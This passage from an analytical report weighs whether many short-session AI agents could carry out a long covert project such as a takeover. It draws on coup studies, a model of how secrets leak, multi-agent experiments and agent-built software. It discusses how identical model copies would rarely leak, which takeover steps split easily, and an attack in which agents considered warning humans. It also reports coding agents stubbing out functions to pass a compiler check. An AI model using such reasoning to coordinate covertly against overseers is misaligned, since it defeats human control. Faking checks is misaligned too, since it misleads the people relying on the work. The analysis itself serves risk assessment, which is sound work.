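By the same arithmetic, even 30 person-years of work would take 30,000 agents about two hours. But according to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, planning began in 2006, four years before the software became public, and people tested it on copies of the equipment. The estimates also leave out the intelligence officers who learned how the site worked and found a way in. Much of the calendar time was probably spent gaining access and waiting for results, and more programmers would not have shortened either.

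Coups show that the decisive part of seizing a state can take little labour. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that military coups are mainly problems of coordination, not battles or popularity contests. Most officers want to avoid fighting other parts of the army and to be on the winning side, so each acts on what they expect the others to do. The plotters win if they convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they try to seize the radio and television stations.

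Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in several in Ghana. Attempts by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and attempts from the lowest ranks succeeded less than a third of the time. He thinks this is partly because senior officers can call meetings and shape what others expect. Soldiers at the bottom usually have to take a broadcasting station by force first.

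The attempted coup in Spain in February 1981 fits this account. About 200 armed men held the parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned other commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to order them to defend the constitution. Most units stayed in their barracks, and the coup collapsed the next day.

The decisive hours of a coup often fit within METR's 16-hour horizon, but their difficulty doesn't come from their length. Plotters get only one chance to announce victory, because a failed announcement would lead everybody to side with the government. Extra labour could help with preparation, such as working out which commanders might waver, but it could not make up for misjudging what those commanders expected from each other. Human soldiers would also have to believe the announcement, so AI systems that attempted a coup would depend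 on the reactions of people they didn't control.

### How fast secrets leak

Large secret projects also have to worry about their own members. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of revealing it in a year, the chance that it comes out within t years is, in his model,

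L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The estimate most favourable to conspirators was about 4 leaks per million people per year.

Suppose that 30,000 people know about a plan that will take three years. With that estimate, the chance that at least one of them reveals it in a given year is about 11.5%, and the chance of exposure within three years is about 29%. With 3,000 people, the three-year chance is under 4%. If each person were ten times as likely to reveal the plan in a given year, the three-year chance for 30,000 people would be 88%.

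The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to know. All three of Grimes's cases came to light, and including secrets that never came out would lower the estimate. But he also counted whole organisations as conspirators, although most of their staff knew nothing of the secret. Counting only those who knew would raise the estimate.

The formula also has problems. The term that multiplies t can never be more than one, so even a plot involving ten million people would have a 37% chance of staying secret for a year. In some of the original graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as time passed, which is impossible, and the journal published a correction.

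The model also treats a single leak as the end of the secret, but a leak may have little effect. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee study in 1966, but it continued until a newspaper reported it in 1972. Security officers on the Manhattan Project dealt with more than 1,500 cases of leaked information. Soviet spies passed detailed reports to Moscow, but the American public learned of the bomb only after its use. A leak ends a secret project when it reaches the wrong people while they can still act on it.

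### Where AI agents differ from people

Adding a copy of an agent to a project takes much less time than adding a person. In Brooks's example, training two new employees takes up a month of a colleague's time. A new copy of a model has the same general skills as the others and needs only the facts of the project, which it can read in seconds if somebody has written them down. Even the ten-page documents that were too much for some relay players would barely slow it down. Adding copies late in a project might therefore help more often than adding people does, although somebody would still have to divide the remaining work among them.

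Copies also share habits from the start. Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) found that teams of online workers who already knew each other performed twice as well on a collaborative task as teams of strangers. Copies of one model have never met, but they would tend to use words the same way and write the kind of notes the others expect. This might prevent some of the clashes between tests and code that LaToza's workers had, because two copies would often interpret a vague description the same way.

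The same similarity makes checking harder. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which compares crowd workflows with chains of calls to language models, lists giving several workers the same task as a way to get different answers. Suppose three people judge a step, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. If three copies of a model have the same error rate but always make the same mistakes, their vote is wrong 20% of the time. A bug like the one that 41 relay players missed could go unnoticed through a much longer chain of copies if none of them tended to look in the right place. Using several different models would help, at least where their weaknesses differ.

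Leaks would also work differently among copies of a model than among people. If one person in 1,000 would report a plot after learning of it, the chance that 3,000 people all stay silent is about 5%. If a given model instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the kind that reports plots, and all its copies behave alike, the chance that 3,000 copies stay silent is 99.9%, and it is the same for 30,000 copies. But if the model is the kind that reports plots, the plot would probably fail as soon as it involved a few copies.

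Real copies fall somewhere between these cases, because the same model can behave differently depending on chance, its instructions and what it has read. For example, some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face considered warning humans. The more alike the copies' choices are, the more Grimes's formula would overstate the protection that large numbers provide.

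## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can test how well copies of a model work together by giving the same job to one agent and to a team. The team may do better because it can do work that one agent can't, or only because it uses more computing. The more careful experiments therefore give the agent and the team the same amount of computing.

### One budget, five ways to organise

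Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, several agents work without contact, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and reviews what comes back.
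- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages with each other over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also some direct messages between workers.

All five arrangements had the same tools and prompts and the same total amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table shows average success rates on the six sets of tasks. Some of the team figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

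| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
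| PlanCraft (crafting puzzles) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The best team did 81% better than a single agent on the financial tasks, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on PlanCraft. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as a single agent.

PlanCraft uses crafting problems from the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The financial questions were easier to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger, another the company's filings and a third the likely effect on operations, and the lead agent could then combine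 their findings.

Communication between agents also used up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens left for reasoning.

That limit comes from the fixed token budget, and a campaign with thirty thousand agents would not have to split 4,800 tokens among them. PlanCraft also can't show whether a team could finish a project that is too long for one agent, because one agent can finish these puzzles in a few steps. The losses still show that dividing work adds overhead, even among copies of the same model.

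Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread, using the extra text that agents produced when coordination failed. With a single agent set at 1, independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. These scores measure wasted effort, and teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The order makes sense, because nobody in an independent team checks anyone else's work, while a lead agent can catch an error before it reaches the final answer. Agents overlooked already established facts about 8% of the time in centralised teams, compared with 24% in independent teams. Once the analysis allowed for other differences between the teams, the spread of errors did not significantly predict success.

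The most robust result was that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Below that rate, teams may or may not help, as the command-line tasks show. Short-horizon agents would be attempting projects on which a single agent nearly always fails, so this result does not rule out that teams would help.

A smaller experiment is relevant to Cotra's idea of manager agents that divide up the work. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams doing web research, and teams with strong workers and a weak leader did better than teams with weak workers and a strong leader. Web research needs little planning, though, so the result may not hold for a six-month software project.

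### How much faster teams work

While Kim and colleagues measured whether teams got the right answer, Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how quickly teams finished. They gave teams of one to five agents three coding jobs, such as writing a library of mathematical functions. Each job had 20 small subtasks, and each subtask had its own tests. In the parallel version of a job, 18 of the subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, and in the serial version, 16 depended on each other.

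For five agents, Amdahl's formula gives maximum speed-ups of about 3.6 for parallel jobs, 1.7 for mixed jobs and 1.2 for serial jobs. The teams' results followed the predicted order, with parallel jobs gaining the most from extra agents and serial jobs gaining almost nothing. On the parallel jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it.

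These results are for teams whose members received their subtasks in advance. When agents divided the work themselves by messaging each other, the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team took longer than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's changes. They also rewrote files teammates had already finished, or started on a function before the code it relied on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

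Copies of a model may need no training when they join a project, but they evidently still interfere with each other's work. One advantage of self-organised teams was that teammates could pick up a slow agent's unfinished work, so the typical wait for the slowest agent was 1.4 seconds instead of 2.6.

Extra agents also used much more computing power. On serial jobs, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. An attacker with plenty of stolen computing power might not mind. But the researchers had already cut the jobs into 20 pieces and listed which depended on which, so the agents didn't have to do that work.

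### Teamwork or just more attempts

Many published studies compare a team of agents with a model that answers once. Five agents that talk for three rounds call the model about 15 times, so the team might do better only because it gets more tries. A fairer comparison would have one model answer many times and use the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of AI agent teams. Five of them compared teams with both a single answer and repeated answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those their lead disappeared against repeated answers. In the eight studies that compared teams with repeated answers or with matched resources, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the average doesn't show how often teams help in general.

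He also ran a test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debated difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with fewer tokens, a difference well within the margin of error. But the debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. This suggests that agents checking a step should give their verdicts before they discuss it.

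In a second test, five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, while six facts that favoured the right one were spread among them so that each saw only two. A single copy that saw everything chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The debating teams did so 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned both of their facts in favour of the right candidate in only 6% of cases.

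A secret campaign might have the same problem. If each agent knew only part of the plan, a leak would do less damage, but the agents would have to notice which of their facts mattered to other agents. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current systems, though, and stronger models may share information much better.

In all these experiments, one agent could at least attempt the whole job. There is little reason to expect a team to do better on questions that fit comfortably into one agent's working memory. Dividing the work is more likely to help when the job is long enough that a single agent's performance declines.

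### How single agents break down on longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out when that happens. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by adding depth, which meant inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks or more filters in a database query. They lengthened website and simulated-robot tasks by adding breadth, which meant joining several separate tasks into one.

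GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 handled the first few extensions, but then their success rates dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on the web tasks and later on the operating-system and database tasks. No kind of task was extended in both depth and breadth, so the results don't show which is harder.

The difference matters for teams, which Wang and colleagues did not test. If an agent can do one web errand but fails when given four together, four agents could take one each. Some of the joined robot tasks would be harder to split up, because stacking one set of blocks may knock over another. Tasks with extra depth are harder still to split up, because the next agent has to know what the previous ones did.

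Bad plans and forgetting caused much of the trouble. In one example, an agent shopping online correctly filters for new products but, after a long series of pages, adds a refurbished one to the basket. The agent can still see the instruction to buy a new product but no longer acts on it.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, found something similar when they put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With 63,000 tokens of padding, the model did the arithmetic about as well as with none, but it left out the required answer line a quarter of the time, which it never did without padding. In 47 of the 51 cases where the line was missing, the number was still right. A fresh agent with a short note would not have this problem, though the note might leave something out.

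### The price of a handoff

Anchan and Sen turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a job is a chain of L steps, and each step adds k tokens to the text an agent must carry. Each extra token raises the risk of failing a step by a small fixed amount, λ. Strictly, λ is the rise in the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which is nearly the same thing when failures are rare. An agent that hands over its work writes a note of s tokens, and each handoff adds a penalty h, which covers whatever the note loses. An h of 0.02 lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

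Now compare one agent that does the whole chain with a series of agents that each do one step. At step t, the lone agent carries k(t − 1) tokens from earlier steps, while a fresh agent carries only the note. The lone agent's extra risk at that step is λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding this up from step 2 to step L gives (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs), and the handoffs cost (L − 1)h. Dividing the work is therefore better when

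L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. If each transaction adds 400 tokens, a note has 300, the penalty for a handoff is 0.02 and λ is five in a million, the right-hand side is 21.5. A single agent therefore does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a relay on longer ones. If the penalty rises to 0.05, the relay does better from 52 transactions. If the agent's accuracy did not fall as its text grew, λ would be zero and the relay would never do better.

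Handing over after every step is usually wasteful. On a long job, the best number of steps per agent, m, is about √(2h/(λk)), which is 4.5 in the example. Quadrupling the handoff overhead h only doubles the best m.

The formula assumes that a handoff sets the work back by the same amount wherever it falls, but in most real projects the amount varies a lot. Handing over a finished checkout page may lose almost nothing, while handing over a half-solved bug may lose nearly everything the agent has learned. An indivisible piece is a stretch of work in which every possible handoff would set the work back too far. So the formula gives the right length for a stint when the work divides evenly, but not the length of the longest indivisible piece.

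### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the formula on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, for which the agent had to keep an exact running balance. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number. A reversal, for example, undid a payment made three to twelve steps before, so the agent had to find the amount in its earlier text or in the note it had received. In the relay, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve amounts.

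The lone agent failed 2.7% of steps when it carried fewer than 2,000 tokens of text and 71% when it carried more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen measured the effect of a handoff separately, by having agents continue the same ledgers with and without a note. From these two measurements they predicted how often each system would succeed, and that a relay would start to outperform the lone agent at about 10 transactions. A system succeeded on a ledger if every step was right, leaving aside percentage fees, and every note passed on the balance correctly. The table gives the share of 100 ledgers that met this standard at each length.

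| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Relay, predicted | Relay, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The relay did better at every length, and every prediction was within nine points of the result. That is impressive for such a simple model, but Anchan and Sen made some of their analysis choices after all the runs had finished. They also tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted changeover at 10 remains untested. The estimated penalty per handoff was 0.036, with an uncertainty range from −0.10 to 0.18, so it might be zero or several times as large. The experiment also used only one fairly small AI model on one task.

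The fees show how errors travel through a relay. Each fee was a percentage of the current balance, so once the balance was wrong, every later fee was wrong too, even if the agent calculated it correctly. In the relay, fee errors rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, as the notes passed the wrong balance from one agent to the next. Ought's relay players similarly inherited a faulty line of code, which 41 of them in turn failed to notice.

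The relay also failed on about nine out of ten of the longest ledgers. Handoffs kept the agents fresh, but nobody checked their work.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Anchan and Sen built their model partly to reconcile two published proofs. Tran and Kiela proved that a single agent does at least as well as a team that passes summaries around, if both use the same amount of reasoning. Their proof uses a principle from information theory that passing a message along can lose information about the original but can't add any. Tang and colleagues proved that a team's advantage over a single agent grows without limit as a task gets deeper.

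The two proofs describe different situations. Tran and Kiela's applies to a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read, however much that is. In the formula, λ is then zero, so every handoff is a pure loss. They knew this was an idealisation, and in an experiment where they heavily corrupted the agent's text, the team did better.

In Tang and colleagues' proof, several agents attempt every step and a selector picks out a correct answer if there is one. Suppose that an agent gets a step right 90% of the time, that three agents try each step, and that the selector finds a correct answer 99% of the time when one exists. The team then gets each step right 98.9% of the time. Over 100 steps, it succeeds 33% of the time, while a single agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so the team is more than 12,000 times as likely to succeed. The proof assumes that agents don't get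 worse with longer text and that handoffs have no drawbacks, so the advantage comes entirely from extra attempts, which have independent errors and aren't counted against the team.

Neither theorem quite fits a takeover by many agents. Equal budgets are the wrong comparison for an attacker with more labour than it can use, so it is more realistic not to count extra attempts against the budget. But Tang and colleagues' result depends on agents not making the same mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

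Both outcomes appeared in a single audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen describe. On ordinary reasoning tests, voting among repeated answers beat six systems that set up teams automatically. Another task hid several investors' transactions in long tables of prices. When an expert designed a team with separate agents for each investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. The automatic systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at two to five times the cost, so a person had to find the right division of labour. The expert's design barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it couldn't do the individual pieces either.

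### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system called MAKER had solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs without making a mistake. The puzzle starts with discs of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and the shortest solution for 20 discs takes 1,048,575.

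An agent that gets 99% of moves right would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. MAKER gives each agent the current position of all the discs and assigns it a single move. Several agents vote on each move until one answer is a set number of votes, k, ahead of the others.

The arithmetic behind this rule is an old problem in probability, known as the gambler's ruin. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the wrong answer wins with probability

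1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

and a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. With p at 99% and k at 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million decisions. A million moves in a row then succeed about 99% of the time, at a cost of just over four votes per move.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed for about 99% success over a million moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
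| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 11 |
| 60% | 46 | 230 |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each vote is right 99% of the time, raising k from 4 to 5 would be enough for a task of 100 million moves. The total cost for N moves is therefore roughly proportional to N × ln N, and Anchan and Sen report that MAKER's cost grows this way.

They also report that the cost rises steeply if each agent does more than one move before the vote. The voters' answers have to match exactly, so an agent that does m moves is useful only if it gets all of them right, and the cost grows like 1/p^m, where p is the chance of getting one move right. If p is 99%, having each agent do 100 moves multiplies the cost by 2.7, and 1,000 moves by about 23,000. This is a strong reason to divide work into the smallest possible steps, where the work allows it.

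The Towers of Hanoi can be split into short tasks almost perfectly. The rule for choosing the next move has been known for more than a century, so nobody has to work out what the million steps are. The position of the discs records everything the next agent needs, so a handoff loses essentially nothing. Anchan and Sen show that a chain this long can succeed only if the loss per handoff is around one in a million or less. At their ledger's loss of 0.036 per handoff, even agents that never made a mistake of their own would get through 100 handoffs only about 3% of the time.

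Voting also works here because two agents that choose the same move give exactly the same answer, and only one answer is right. Thirty agents judging whether an official could be trusted could also vote, but the majority might share a mistaken idea of how such people behave. Even rare shared mistakes would matter over a long chain. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance at each step that every copy makes the same error. A task of a million steps would then contain ten such errors on average, and the chance of avoiding them all would be about 1 in 22,000, however many agents vote.

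MAKER therefore shows that splitting a task into a chain of a million short pieces does not in itself prevent success, even when the agents are often wrong. Parts of a takeover, such as copying files to many servers and confirming that each copy is intact, might come close to these conditions. Strategy, recruitment and concealment are far from meeting them, mainly because nobody could write out the steps in advance.

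### What the experiments leave out

The tasks in all these experiments are short. Anchan and Sen's experiment used 40,600 model calls and took 27 minutes in total. Kim and colleagues limited each attempt to 4,800 tokens, while METR allowed 32 million for one attempt at a task. The longest task by far, the Towers of Hanoi, is long only in the number of moves. So the experiments provide little evidence about the indivisible pieces of work that worry people like Newman, which take a person weeks because the problem takes that long to understand.

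Nobody worked against the agents in any of these experiments. The Minecraft recipes stayed the same, and no bank employee asked about an odd transaction. Ledger entries don't change when somebody notices a pattern in them. Errors also usually had minor consequences. When code failed a test, the coding agents only had to try again.

Researchers also knew the right answers and could score the agents' answers automatically, which let them run thousands of trials. This favours tasks for which a checker is easy to build. Where no checker exists, dividing the work better may only produce unreliable results faster, and an experiment that needs a known answer can't measure this.

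The largest teams were also small. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. They leave open whether much larger groups would start to specialise or organise themselves in useful ways. Their newer tests, on software bugs and command-line tasks, used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 points.

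Newer models could change the results in either direction. GPT-5, one of the strongest models in Kim and colleagues' tests, had a time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A stronger model passes the 45% line on more tasks, and a team adds little on those. But it can also handle the pieces of harder jobs that its predecessors couldn't, as GPT-5 did with the investors' transactions, and it may work better with others.

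## Large software projects built by many short agent sessions

Several engineers have let teams of agents work for days or weeks on projects far larger than any in the controlled experiments. Their accounts are the closest thing to a direct test of whether many short sessions can complete a long project. However, none of the projects had a comparison group, and all the engineers worked for companies that sell AI models or coding tools.

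### A C compiler in 2,000 sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. He wanted it to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In two weeks, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The average session therefore cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the finished program. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, sessions would have averaged only about 2.7 hours.

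Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. When a session ended, a loop started a new one with the same instructions and no memory of the last. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that merged their work accepted one claim and made the other agent choose again. After finishing, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted its claim.

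The team had no manager, and the agents couldn't send each other messages. Most of them took the next most obvious problem. The agents kept files on the state of the project, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list what it had already tried.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because he thought the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. He kept test output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the agents' working memory. Agents left alone would spend hours running tests, so by default each ran a random sample of 1% or 10% of them. An agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, and the different samples together covered all the tests.

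### Sixteen agents and one bug

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they reached the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one.

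Carlini used GCC, a long-established free compiler, to get the agents working in parallel again. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. If one file in 1,000 were causing the failure, halving the number of suspect files each time would find it in about ten tries. Because the agents tested different sets of files, they found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs required another technique.

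Most of the kernel's bugs evidently did not depend on each other. They had to be fixed one after another only because the original test gave a single result for the whole kernel, so each bug stayed hidden until the one before it was fixed. A project's serial depth can therefore depend on its checker as well as on the work itself. But this remedy needed a finished compiler that did the job correctly, and in Carlini's account he came up with it, not the agents.

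### What the compiler still could not do

The compiler built working Linux kernels for three types of processor, but needed GCC's help for one of them. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC processor requires a small piece of code in an older 16-bit format that can't exceed 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. The compiler also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that runs. Its programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

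Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. The agents couldn't meet the size limit, even though checking a file's size is easy and they could have tried as often as Carlini was willing to pay for.

A stronger model made more difference. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. METR estimates, imprecisely, that Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. This suggests that what a team of agents can build depends heavily on what each agent can do.

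### Hundreds of agents and a web browser

The coding-tool company Cursor tried a larger team, using hundreds of agents to write a web browser. Its engineer Wilson Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* how the company arrived at a way of organising them. A single agent with a detailed plan soon lost track of what it was doing and kept declaring the job finished.

Lin then gave a group of agents equal roles and one shared file for recording who was doing what. Only one agent at a time could change the file, and agents kept it locked too long or forgot to unlock it. Twenty agents got as much done as one to three. They also chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

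Carlini's agents also had equal roles, but they claimed each task with a separate file, so they rarely had to wait for one another. A list of failing tests served as their plan, so nobody had to write one.

Cursor's next version had a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge that decided whether to run another round. It worked better, but the slowest worker held up the others, and the plan couldn't change when the agents discovered something new. Combining the planner and the lead solved that problem, but the combined agent had so many duties that it sometimes stopped handing out work or did the work itself.

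The final design resembles Cotra's idea of manager agents. A top planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Each worker receives one task, has no information about the rest of the system, and sends back a report that includes its concerns and any departures from its instructions. Planners keep receiving these reports after they consider their work finished, so they can revise the plan. According to an interview by the programmer Simon Willison, most changes did not conflict, because the system divided the work into tasks that rarely overlapped.

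Too much checking also slowed the team down. Cursor at first had one agent review and merge everyone's work, and hundreds of workers queued for it. When Lin required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole team, because many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. He got much more done by accepting a small, steady number of errors and leaving a final clean-up for later. This was safe because errors in code stay where they are until somebody repairs them, but it would be a bad policy for a bank transfer that might alert the police.

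At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour. According to The Decoder, it ran for a week without human intervention, and the project grew to roughly a million lines of code. Willison tried the browser and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it displayed pages mostly correctly, with visible flaws. Cursor's chief executive claimed only that it more or less worked (Fortune, 2026).

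People also guided the system after starting it. An early version of the browser had a structure that could never have supported a complete one, which Lin blames on the original instructions. They told agents to implement the web's technical standards, and the agents spent their time on obscure features. Cursor rewrote the instructions as it learned, and Lin says that taste, judgement and direction came from humans. The agents were better at recovering from damage. The code broke badly during a later restructuring, and they got it working again in a few days.

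Models can learn some of this organisation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model to work as a small company in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They rewarded the group only for its joint result. During training on software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Fewer opening plans simply split the program into components, and more separated building, testing and review.

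The trained groups gained most on office-type work that is easy to divide. They did no better than a single agent on coding benchmarks, and with the same amount of computing, most of their advantage was speed. Two other models without this training scored lower as a company than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

### Translating half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and its team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had agents translate the whole program into Rust, a language that rules out many of those errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

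Jarred Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the result became a guide for all the agents. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. He organised the job as about 50 such loops, with up to 64 agents running at once.

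None of the translated code worked at first. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner sorted by file and divided among the agents. After that, the agents worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes, and they made more than a million separate checks. Willison considered these tests crucial to the project's success. The number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in two days.

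The agents sometimes satisfied the checker without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder began undoing each other's changes. In both cases he changed the instructions for the loop instead of repairing the code, and he spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems.

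His reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. He gave them only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume it was wrong. They caught many bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that freed memory another part of the program was still using. Copies of a model evidently don't have to miss all the same mistakes if they have different information and instructions.

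Tests and reviewers missed 19 faults that the team found after merging the new version. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a check from the version that users run, along with a necessary action inside the check.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. The 64 agents worked at most about 17,000 hours over the 11 days, so an agent-hour was worth at least a third of a person-hour, even with slow tests, crashed machines and repeated reviews. At that rate, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would supply about 130 person-years of work a day instead of 360, though Sumner's estimate of the human labour is only a guess.

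| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | About a million lines | 535,496 lines to translate |
| Agents at once | 16 | Several hundred | Up to 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | One week for the main run | 11 days |
| Cost | About $20,000 | Not published | About $165,000 |
| What the agents had to check against | Test suites and GCC | Web standards and written instructions | The original program and its tests |
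| Result | Works on many programs, with gaps | Displays pages, with visible flaws | In use, after 19 known faults |

The quality of the result is more closely related to the quality of the checker than to the number of agents. Bun's agents also had the easiest planning, because the program was already designed and divided into files.

### Why easy checking makes horizons look longer

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used Carlini's compiler and some of his own builds to explain why agents do so well on projects like these. The agents can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving the program until it passes them. A bad decision rarely matters, because the tests reveal it and another attempt corrects it. Different agents can also write different tests, so one agent's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole set.

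In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% horizon on software tasks of this kind was between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed no new ideas and the agents' budget was about what the work would cost with humans. That is about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

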